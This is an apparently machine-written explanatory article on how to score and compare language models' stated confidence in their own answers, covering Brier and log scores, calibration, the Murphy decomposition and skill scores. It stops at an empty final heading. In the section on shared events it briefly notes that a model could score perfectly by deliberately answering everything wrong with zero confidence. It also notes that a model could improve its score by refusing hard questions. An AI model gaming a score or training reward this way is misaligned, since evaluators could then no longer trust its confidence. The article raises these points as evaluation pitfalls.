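# Comparing Language Models' Confidence Scores When Their Accuracy Differs

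## Scoring how confident a model is in its own answers

After a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question, a user can ask how likely the answer is to be right. The model replies with a number, and anyone who knows the right answer can grade both the answer and the number. Researchers want these numbers because confident mistakes are harder to catch than hesitant ones. If a model's confidence is reliably low when it is wrong, a system can send its low-confidence answers to a person or a stronger model. Researchers also use the numbers to rank models, which is difficult because each model's numbers apply to its own answers, and different models get different questions right.

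### One item, from question to score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to fifteen models. One of their sample questions asks for the third decimal digit of √867, multiplied by √456 and rounded to the nearest whole number. Below the four options stands an instruction to reply with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, the probability that the chosen letter is correct; 100 means certainty and 25 means a blind guess among four.

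The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the third decimal digit is 4, and 4 × 21.354 is about 85.4, which rounds to 85. A model that rounds the root to 29.445 before reading the digit gets 5 instead, and its answer is 107. Suppose the options include both numbers, and a model chooses 107 with a probability of 90%.

That question is one *item*, meaning a question that every model in the comparison answers. The model's *confidence*, c, is the probability it gives for its own answer, here 0.90. *Correctness*, z, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one; here it is 0. The model's *accuracy*, a, is the average of z over all items.

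Two formulas turn c and z into a penalty. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean over the items of

(c − z)²

and the *log score*, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to Good in 1952, is the mean of

−ln(probability given to what happened).

The probability the model gave to what happened is c if its answer was right and 1 − c if it was wrong. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. The model that chose 107 has a Brier score of (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81. It gave a probability of 0.10 to being wrong, so its log score is −ln 0.10 = 2.303 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it had chosen 85 with the same confidence, its Brier score would have been 0.01 and its log score 0.105 nats.

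Before computing these scores, evaluators make several choices that differ from study to study. The confidence and the correctness label have to describe the same answer by the same model, as Kim and Kang (2026) state explicitly in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Outside multiple choice, evaluators also have to decide what counts as correct. For example, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, accept a free-text answer when it scores above 0.5 on a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Instead of asking the model for its confidence, researchers can compute the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, but that probability depends heavily on the text placed before the answer. When Kim and Kang changed only that text and held the answers fixed, the average probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The formulas work for either kind of confidence,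 but a comparison should not mix them.

Evaluators must also decide how to score replies with no usable confidence number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer with confidence 0.25, for an average penalty of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the evaluators instead ask for the probability in a follow-up message and drop any reply they cannot read. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, dropping replies improves the score of a model that refuses the hard questions. It also means the models are no longer scored on the same items. Under ffrench-Constant and colleagues' method, however, a poor model can improve its score by refusing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst model on their list, averaged 0.367, so it would have roughly halved its penalty by refusing every question.

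### What a wrong answer costs

The two scores agree fairly well about right answers. They part company over confident wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Brier, answer right | Brier, answer wrong | Log, answer right | Log, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

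When a model's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the Brier penalty increases by a fifth, while the log penalty doubles. A mean log score can therefore depend heavily on a handful of items. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about real-world events, reports both scores for models with live web access. Gemini 3 Flash has a better Brier score than GPT-4o, 0.115 against 0.159, but a much worse log score, 1.774 nats against 0.736. A few wrong answers given with near-certainty would produce this pattern.

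A single wrong answer given with confidence 1.0 makes the average logarithmic penalty infinite. Evaluators avoid this by *clipping* the confidences. They pick a small number ε, lower every confidence above 1 − ε to 1 − ε, and raise every confidence below ε to ε. The largest possible penalty is then −ln ε. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use ε = 0.001, which caps the penalty at 6.9 nats. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses ε = 0.000001, which caps it at 13.8 nats.

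The choice of ε determines most of the log score for a model that often gives a confidence of 100, and Raghu and colleagues note that stated confidences often cluster near 0.95 or 1.00. For example, a model that is right on 95% of items and says 100 every time has a mean log score of 0.346 with ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.000001, its score is 0.691, almost the same as the 0.693 of a model that says 50 to everything. For such models, a log score is close to uninterpretable unless ε is reported. Clipping also erases distinctions, since all confidences between 1 − ε and 1 are scored the same, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the loss is minor when ε is small. When confidences are whole percentages, there is a case for a larger ε, such as 0.005, because a reply of 100 may stand for anything from 99.5 upwards.

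### Why honesty pays under both scores

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. Suppose the model's real chance of being right on an item is p, and it states c. Its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The choice of c affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when c = p. For the log score, the expected penalty is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c is zero only at c = p, which is the minimum because the curve bends upwards everywhere. Bani-Harouni and colleagues give this proof for a model that rates its own answers, and base their training of a model on it.

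Some reasonable-looking scores reward a model for overstating its confidence. One example is the absolute difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right gets an average penalty of 0.42 if it states 0.7 but only 0.30 if it states 1.0, so it does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference, the average penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the model does better by stating 0.7.

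Proper scores can still rank two forecasts differently when both misstate the true chance. If the true chance is 0.8, stating 0.9 and stating 0.7 both give an expected Brier score of 0.17, but their expected log scores are 0.545 and 0.526 respectively, where lower is better. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that, for any outcome more likely than not, understating its chance gives a better expected log score than overstating it by the same amount.

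### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. *Discrimination* is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

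A model that answers 100 items, gets 70 right, and assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for finding the 30 mistakes because they are all the same. If the model instead assigned 0.99 to each of the 70 right answers and 0.92 to each of the 30 wrong ones, a threshold of 0.95 would separate them without error. But the model would be very poorly calibrated, because none of the answers assigned 0.92 would be right.

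The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The flat 0.70 forecasts have an ECE of zero. The 0.99 and 0.92 forecasts both fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.969 and accuracy is 0.70, so their ECE is 0.269. ECE is notorious for depending on the choice of bins, and here finer bins that separate the two groups would raise it slightly, to 0.283.

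The flat forecasts have a Brier score of 0.210, better than the 0.254 of the perfectly sorted ones. The Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and a third part that comes from the outcomes themselves, and here the calibration error outweighs the other two. A lower Brier score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues, like many others, interpret it that way. In their own results, Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a higher ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Both gaps exceed the spread between repeat runs.

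Larger studies also find that calibration and the ranking of errors can vary separately. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that well-calibrated models did not necessarily rank their errors well. Raghu and colleagues, working with models that carry out tasks in many steps, found that remapping the stated probabilities could change proper scores substantially while leaving the order of cases nearly unchanged. This suggests that a user with past results can often correct poor calibration afterwards, for example by replacing a stated 0.92 with the share of past answers at 0.92 that were right, but no order-preserving remapping can separate right and wrong answers that have the same stated probability.

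A model's stated confidence is sometimes both poorly calibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal activations. The probe's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, while the stated numbers were systematically too high and separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Evidently, a model's activations can contain usable information about its own correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect.

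### Shared events and own answers

Scoring rules were developed for forecasts of outside events. When two forecasters each give a probability of rain for tomorrow, both are scored against the same outcome z. The same is true when two language models estimate the chance that a given candidate will win an election. Because the event is the same, the p(1 − p) term in the expected Brier penalty above is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving a comparison of their forecasts.

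When each model rates its own answers, the event being predicted is "this model is right". The base rate of that event is the model's accuracy, which differs between models, so it does not cancel when their scores are compared. Suppose one model has a 0.9 chance of being right on an item and says 0.9, while another has a 0.6 chance and says 0.6. Each states its true chance of being right, but their expected Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.24. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* with two models that say 1.0 to everything. If one is right on 80% of items and the other on 60%, they score 0.20 and 0.40, although their confidence behaviour is identical.

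Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being correct, but this does not ensure that scores are comparable between two models with different outcomes.

A weather forecaster cannot control whether it rains, but a model chooses the answers on which its confidence is scored. A model that deliberately answered every item wrong and stated a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score of zero on both rules. This case is extreme, but it matters when the scores are used as a training signal. Bani-Harouni and colleagues generate the answer first, hold it fixed, and apply the reward only to the confidence, so that training does not change the answers.

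A benchmark can mix outcomes that all models share with outcomes that differ by model. On the yes-or-no questions of *WORLDREASONER*, Chi and colleagues score the probability that a model gives to "yes", and the outcome is the same for every model. On the multiple-choice questions, they score the model's confidence in the option it picked, so the outcome depends on which option that was. Their published Brier score averages over both kinds of question. They also exclude, for each model, any question that opened before the end of that model's training data, which leaves 55 questions for GPT-5.4 and 118 for GPT-4o. So even the yes-or-no scores do not cover the same set of outcomes for every model.

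### What "better confidence" can mean

Someone who asks which of two models has the better confidence may have any of three questions in mind.

The mean Brier or log score directly shows which model has the lowest loss when its answers and confidence are judged together. Accuracy affects the result, as it should, because someone relying on the answers is better off when more of them are right.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Calibration matters to a user who takes "80%" at face value, for instance to decide whether a second check is worthwhile. A weak model can be better calibrated than a more accurate one if its stated confidence is as low as its accuracy.

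Discrimination measures how well a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This is what matters when a system sends the least confident tenth of its answers to a human reviewer, because only the order of the scores determines which answers are sent.

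## How accuracy changes the Brier score and the log score

Suppose a model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The best it can do is to state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its Brier score and log score then depend only on its accuracy, and this effect is large enough to outweigh most differences in how well models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

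### The best constant forecast

The formula for the expected Brier penalty on one item also holds for a model with accuracy a that states the same confidence q every time. Its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (q − a)².

The best constant forecast is therefore the model's own accuracy, with a Brier score of a(1 − a). The log score is also lowest at q = a, where it equals

H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

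the *entropy* of an event with probability a.

| Accuracy a | Brier score, a(1 − a) | Log score, H(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.199 |

The formulas are symmetric around an accuracy of 50%, so a model that is right on 10% of items and reports 10% confidence on each has the same scores as one that is right on 90% and reports 90% confidence on each.

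Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, compares the effect of changing the true probability with that of misstating it. The same calculation applies to a model's confidence in its own answers. If a model's chance of being right drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and it states the new chance correctly, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.07. If the chance stays at 0.9 but the model states 0.8, its expected score gets worse by only 0.01.

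### Splitting the score into three parts

Most models vary their confidence from item to item. To handle this, group the answers by stated confidence. Group k contains a share w_k of the items, all with confidence c_k, and a share a_k of its answers are right. Within a group the confidence is constant, so the formula above gives a mean penalty of (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k). The average over all groups is

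Brier = Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² + Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k).

The weighted average of the a_k is a, so the last sum equals a(1 − a) − Σ w_k(a_k − a)². Substituting this gives

Brier = a(1 − a) + Σ w_k(c_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k(a_k − a)².

These terms are, in order, the *uncertainty*, the *reliability* and the *resolution*. Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 for weather forecasts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra line by line. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which is also the score of the best constant forecast. Reliability is the calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between confidence levels, and higher is better.

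The log score splits in the same way, with a different measure of distance in place of the squares. If the true chance is x and a model states y, its average log penalty exceeds the minimum by

D(x‖y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The split is then

Log = H(a) + Σ w_k D(a_k‖c_k) − Σ w_k D(a_k‖a).

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives such a split for every strictly proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows how to compute the parts without a divergence formula. The evaluator replaces each stated confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right, then scores these recalibrated forecasts. Reliability is how much recalibration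 improves the score. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast a.

### Models A and B

Two invented models show what the split adds. Model A states a confidence of 0.9 on half of the items and is right on 90% of them. It states 0.3 on the other half and is right on 30% of them, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Model B states 0.9 on every item and is right on 90% of them. Both models are perfectly calibrated.

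| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier: uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier: reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Brier: resolution | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | **0.15** | **0.09** |
| Log: uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| Log: reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Log: resolution | 0.205 | 0 |
| **Log score** | **0.468** | **0.325** |

A's accuracy is 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.3 on the other half. Each differs from its overall accuracy by 0.3, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Its log score is the average of H(0.9) = 0.325 and H(0.3) = 0.611.

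B has the better score under both rules, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find its mistakes. On 1,000 items, A makes 400 mistakes, and 350 of them are among the 500 answers it gave with confidence 0.3. A reviewer who reads those 500 answers catches all 350. B makes 100 mistakes, and a reviewer who reads any 500 of its answers catches about 50. In both cases about 50 mistakes remain. If the reviewer reads fewer than 500 answers, fewer mistakes remain in B's answers than in A's. B's better score therefore fairly reflects how useful its answers are, but not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

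A's confidence scores would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well to make up for its lower accuracy. To match B's Brier score while staying calibrated at 60% accuracy, A would need a resolution of 0.15. If it gave half its answers one confidence score and the other half another, it would have to be right on about 99% of one half and 21% of the other.

If A had instead stated 0.95 and 0.5 on the same two halves, its resolution would be unchanged, but its reliability term would rise to (0.05² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.021, which would raise its Brier score to 0.171. Its log score would rise by 0.051, to 0.519.

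Bröcker also proves that a better-informed forecast has at least as much resolution as a less informed one. One forecast counts as better informed than another if the second can be imitated statistically by adding randomness to the first. For example, A's confidences are better informed than a constant 0.6 on A's answers. The proof covers only forecasts of the same event, so it doesn't apply to A and B, which predict different events.

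B has an ECE of zero, like the earlier flat 0.70 forecasts. This is why *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE can be misleading on its own.

### Low calibration error near the base rate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar pattern in real data. They wanted a gate that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. They compared eight methods for scoring the answers of one small open model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Of the 10,705 test answers, 81% were right, and 98.5% were to questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each question is about a given passage.

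The last column below gives the Brier score after *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps the scores to probabilities without changing their order.

| Source of the confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Brier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on the model's activations | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
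| Separate model built for yes-or-no decisions | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Same model judging the answer in a second call | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant forecast | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | – |

The stated confidences took only 8 distinct values over all the test answers, and the second-call judgments took 13. Both clustered near the share of right answers, which kept their reliability error and their resolution low. The separate decision model had the same combination without clustering. Its scores were spread over a continuous range and well calibrated across it, but their resolution was no higher than the second-call judgments'.

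The trained predictor's Brier score was no better than the constant forecast's, because its reliability error and its resolution almost cancelled out. This cancellation hid a large difference in usefulness. When the threshold was set so that 95% of accepted answers were right, the gate could accept 62.1% of the answers using the trained predictor and none using the stated confidences.

The trained predictor had an advantage because it learned from about 75,000 graded answers to questions from the same two datasets, while the stated confidences involved no training. A larger model might also state its confidence better. Egen AI, a consulting company, funded the study and employs both researchers. But the Brier comparison is fair because all the methods scored answers by the same model, and accuracy was almost the same (80%) in the separate run needed for the stated confidences. The uncertainty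 term was therefore nearly equal for every method, which is not true of A and B.

### What binning does to the estimates

The three-part split assumes that many answers share each confidence value. If almost every answer has its own value, the evaluator has to group nearby values into bins, and the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert explains that they add up to the score obtained by replacing each confidence with the average of its bin. Expanding the squares shows that, within each bin, the original score minus this binned score equals the variance of the confidences minus twice their covariance with correctness.

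In the extreme case, all of model A's answers go in one bin. The mean confidence and the share right are both 0.6, so reliability and resolution are both zero and the parts add up to 0.24. The true Brier score is 0.15. The variance and the covariance are both 0.09 here, so the gap is 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.09, which matches 0.15 − 0.24.

Very narrow bins cause a different problem because each holds few answers. The share of correct answers in a bin can then be far from its long-run value by chance. Reliability error and resolution are both calculated from squared differences, so these chance deviations inflate both on average. With one answer per bin, every share is 0 or 1, and the estimated resolution equals the whole uncertainty term even if the confidences are random. For the same reason, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split overestimates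 how much recalibration could improve the score.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured this bias in a simulation where the true values were known. Each of 100 trials had 250 forecasts with six possible probabilities. The true reliability was 0.034 and the true resolution 0.029, and the estimates of both were about 0.003 too high on average, which is roughly a tenth. A correction by Ferro and Fricker, which subtracts an estimate of the contribution from luck, reduced the average error to −0.001 for reliability and −0.0003 for resolution. The corrected estimates can be negative, which is impossible for the true values.

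The Brier score itself doesn't require bins, so evaluators should compute it from the original confidences. The bias matters when someone claims that one model has more resolution than another, particularly if one model uses many more distinct confidence values.

### The same confidence at different accuracies

Two models may also use the same confidence but differ in accuracy. Multiplying out the formula for a constant confidence q gives

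Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q).

For a fixed confidence q, the Brier score is linear in accuracy a. Higher accuracy lowers the score when q is above 0.5 and raises it when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.5, the score is 0.25 regardless of accuracy. The log score is also linear in a, and its slope changes sign at q = 0.5.

| Constant confidence | Brier, 60% right | Brier, 90% right | Log, 60% right | Log, 90% right |
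|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.865 | 1.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.984 | 0.325 |

A model that always states 0.3 is predicting that it will usually be wrong, so each additional right answer counts against it.

Some of accuracy's effect on the Brier score can be a real improvement in calibration rather than an artefact. When a model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 goes from 60% to 90% accuracy, its Brier score falls by 0.24. The lower uncertainty term accounts for 0.15 of this, and the other 0.09 comes from better calibration, because the model's confidence now matches its accuracy.

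Even when a model's confidence varies, its Brier score changes linearly with accuracy if its mean penalty on right answers and its mean penalty on wrong answers stay fixed. The score is a times the first mean plus (1 − a) times the second. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that a measure built from the base rate and these two means is unaffected by changes in the base rate only if it depends on the two means alone. Yang and colleagues handle the dependence on accuracy by comparing models at matched accuracy.

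### Is a Brier score near 0.25 bad?

A constant confidence of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of 0.25. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of prediction-market questions, includes a guide to reading Brier scores: 0.20 means good calibration, 0.25 means random guessing and 0.33 means poor calibration. The guide limits the 0.25 figure to balanced outcomes, and every model on the benchmark forecasts the same events. Such a scale can be badly wrong when models rate their own answers.

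For example, a model that is right on 90% of items and always states 0.57 has a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.33² = 0.199. On the guide's scale this is good calibration, although the model's confidence is 33 points too low. A model that has a 50% chance of being right on every item and always states 0.50 is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, and no forecaster could do better on its answers.

Hoessly shows that forecasts can also vary a lot and still have a Brier score close to 0.25. In one of his simulations, the true probabilities followed a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0.5, mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecaster knew each one exactly. In samples of 1,000, the median Brier score was about 0.23, only 0.022 better than a constant forecast's.

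Whether a Brier score of 0.25 is bad depends on accuracy. At 50% accuracy it may be the best possible score, while at 90% it is almost three times the constant-forecast score of 0.09. Skill scores account for this by dividing the Brier score by the constant-forecast score.

### Can good forecasts score worse than a(1 − a)?

With unlimited data, a calibrated model cannot have a Brier score above a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy, because its reliability error is zero and resolution can only lower the score. A forecaster scores above this level only if its reliability error is larger than its resolution. In Siegert's simulation, the forecaster gives the true probability in five of six cases but gives 100% in the sixth, where the true probability is 55%. Its expected score is 0.215, slightly worse than the 0.210 of a constant forecast.

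In a finite sample, even perfect forecasts can exceed a(1 − a) when the evaluator computes a from that sample. Hoessly simulated samples of 300 with a forecaster that knew every true probability. When these were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, 6.0% of samples had a score above the limit. When they were spread between 0.3 and 0.7, 3.0% did. (The heading of Hoessly's table has the inequality the other way round, but his text and a rough calculation of the sampling spread both support this reading.)

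Suppose model B's long-run accuracy is 90%, and it gets 186 of 200 test items right, or 93%. The constant forecast computed from the sample scores 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651. B, whose confidence stays at 0.9, scores 0.0651 + 0.03² = 0.0660. B scores worse than a(1 − a) in every sample where its accuracy isn't exactly 90%, because the constant forecast is set to the sample's own accuracy. Hoessly states that for perfect forecasts the probability of exceeding the limit goes to zero as the sample grows, but this requires the true probabilities to vary between items. For B, the excess gets smaller as the sample grows but no less likely.

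A small excess over a(1 − a) is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, particularly for a model whose confidence hardly varies.

### Tests that mix easy and hard questions

A single average can also hide large differences in accuracy or base rate between parts of a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions about future events. Half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster that states only these base rates gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, for an average of 0.149.

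Suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but states 50% on all the coin-flip questions, which make up the other half of the test. Its average Brier score is 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves its score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.10, which is clearly better, because predicting the rare events perfectly instead of stating their base rate improves the score on those questions by only 0.0475.

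The ranking stays the same under the log score, but the gap is much smaller because the log score leaves more room for improvement on rare events, relative to coin-flip questions, than the Brier score does. The forecaster that is perfect on rare events scores 0.693/2 = 0.347. To get a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin-flip questions while staying calibrated, the other forecaster could state 0.82 on half of them and 0.18 on the rest. Its log score would then be 0.477 on those questions and 0.199 on the rare events, for an average of 0.338.

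When models rate their own answers, the base rate of correct answers differs between models as well as between questions. One model may get 95% of a set of questions right while another gets only half right. This limits what a comparison of resolution can show, because a model with accuracy a can have a resolution of at most a(1 − a). Even if model B identified all its mistakes, its resolution would be 0.09, which model A reaches while separating its right answers from its wrong ones much less well.

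## Skill scores: comparing a model with a constant forecast

Meteorologists faced this problem first. Rain is easier to forecast in a desert than on a wet coast, so a forecaster can have a lower Brier score just by working in the desert. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. When the situations differ, meteorologists usually use a *skill score*, which compares each forecaster's score with that of a simple reference forecast of the same events. For a language model that rates its own answers, the obvious reference is a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy.

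### From the three parts to a skill score

The skill score is

skill = 1 − S / S_ref,

where S is the model's mean Brier or log score and S_ref is the reference forecast's mean score on the same answers. Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the reference, and negative for worse ones, with no lower limit. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes it as the gain over the reference, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring.

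If the reference is the model's own accuracy a, its Brier score is a(1 − a), the uncertainty term of the three-part split. Substituting the split for S gives

Brier skill = (resolution − reliability error) / uncertainty.

The log skill score has the same form. It is the log score's resolution minus its reliability error, divided by H(a). For a calibrated model, the reliability error is zero and the resolution is H(a) − Σ w_k H(a_k), the average drop in entropy from learning the model's confidence. Its log skill is therefore the share of the entropy of correctness that its confidence explains, which statisticians call the uncertainty coefficient. Its Brier skill is likewise the share of the variance of correctness that its confidence explains, and miscalibration lowers both scores.

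The last column of the table shows model A after it overstates its confidence, with 0.95 and 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 0.3.

| | Model A | Model B | Model A, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.171 |
| **Brier skill** | **0.375** | **0** | **0.286** |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.325 | 0.519 |
| **Log skill** | **0.305** | **0** | **0.228** |

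A's Brier skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375, and its log skill is 1 − 0.468/0.673 ≈ 0.305. B has the better score under both rules, but A has the higher skill under both, even when A is overconfident. A's higher skill correctly reflects that only its confidence helps to find mistakes, but A still makes four times as many mistakes as B.

A skill score doesn't show by itself how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with 60% accuracy that always states 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.33 and a skill of −0.375, while one with the same accuracy that always states 0.6 has a skill of 0. Neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the difference in skill comes entirely from calibration. Confidence scores that do separate them can still have near-zero skill if they are poorly calibrated, as with Alves and Vermeersch's trained predictor before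 rescaling.

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score that is a plain average over items can give every uninformative forecast the same expected score. Let S₁(c) be the penalty for stating c when the answer is right, and S₀(c) the penalty when it is wrong. If accuracy is a, a constant forecast c has an expected penalty of aS₁(c) + (1 − a)S₀(c). For this to be the same at every c, its slope must be zero everywhere, so the ratio of slopes S₀′/S₁′ must equal −a/(1 − a) at every c. But a proper score needs a ratio of −c/(1 − c), which changes with c. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to skill scores computed from the sample, though they don't prove it. They would keep properness and let uninformative forecasts score differently. This seems right for model confidence too, because rewarding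 false confidence is the worse flaw in a score.

### Which reference to use

The table gives the Brier skill of A and B against five references. The common accuracy is 0.75, the average of the two models' accuracies.

| Reference | What the evaluator learns | Skill, A | Skill, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy on the test items | Whether the confidence beats the best constant, chosen with hindsight | 0.375 | 0 |
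| Model's own accuracy on held-out items | Whether it beats a constant that a user could have chosen beforehand | 0.375 | 0 |
| Constant 0.75 on each model's answers | Whether it beats a constant that ignores which model is answering | 0.429 | 0.20 |
| Random guess among four options, confidence 0.25 | Whether answers and confidence together beat guessing | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Constant 0.5 | Whether the confidence beats having no opinion | 0.40 | 0.64 |

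The last two rows use the same reference score for both models. It is 0.1875 for guessing, the baseline ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, and 0.25 for the constant forecast of 0.5. With a shared reference score R, 1 − S_A/R is greater than 1 − S_B/R exactly when S_A is less than S_B, so the skill scores rank the models in the same order as the raw scores.

When the reference forecast is the models' average accuracy, 0.75, the ranking depends on how the evaluator calculates the reference score. A constant forecast of 0.75 scores 0.24 + 0.15² = 0.2625 on A's answers and 0.09 + 0.15² = 0.1125 on B's. With these separate reference scores, A has the higher skill score. If the evaluator instead uses 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for both models, B is ahead again, at 0.52 to 0.20. A paper that says only that it used "the average accuracy" as its reference doesn't tell readers which of these calculations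 produced its ranking.

A chance baseline can mislead in a similar way. The score of 0.1875 is for a guesser that picks its own answers at random. Stating 0.25 on the model's actual answers scores 0.3625 for A and 0.5125 for B, because a 25% forecast gets worse as the model gets more answers right. Measured against that forecast, B's skill would be 0.82, mostly because B is accurate and the forecast ignores its accuracy.

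Using held-out accuracy as the constant forecast gives the same skill as using test accuracy only if the two sets are equally hard. Suppose a model was right on 90% of earlier items but only 70% of the test items, and it lowered its confidence to 0.7 on every test item. A constant forecast of 0.9 scores 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25 on the test, so the model's skill against it is 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16. Against a constant forecast of 0.7, the model's test accuracy, its skill is zero. Skill measured against test accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the model's ability to notice that a set of questions is harder than usual.

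The accuracy an evaluator chooses must be the rate of the event that the confidence is about. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a fire-reasoning benchmark, gives partial credit in its accuracy figure but scores confidence on whether an item is entirely correct. A report with eight of nine required parts right adds 8/9 to accuracy but has z = 0. If average partial credit were 0.8 and only 40% of items were entirely correct, the reference score would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Using the published accuracy would instead give 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which would make most models' skill look far too low.

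### A different measure with the same name

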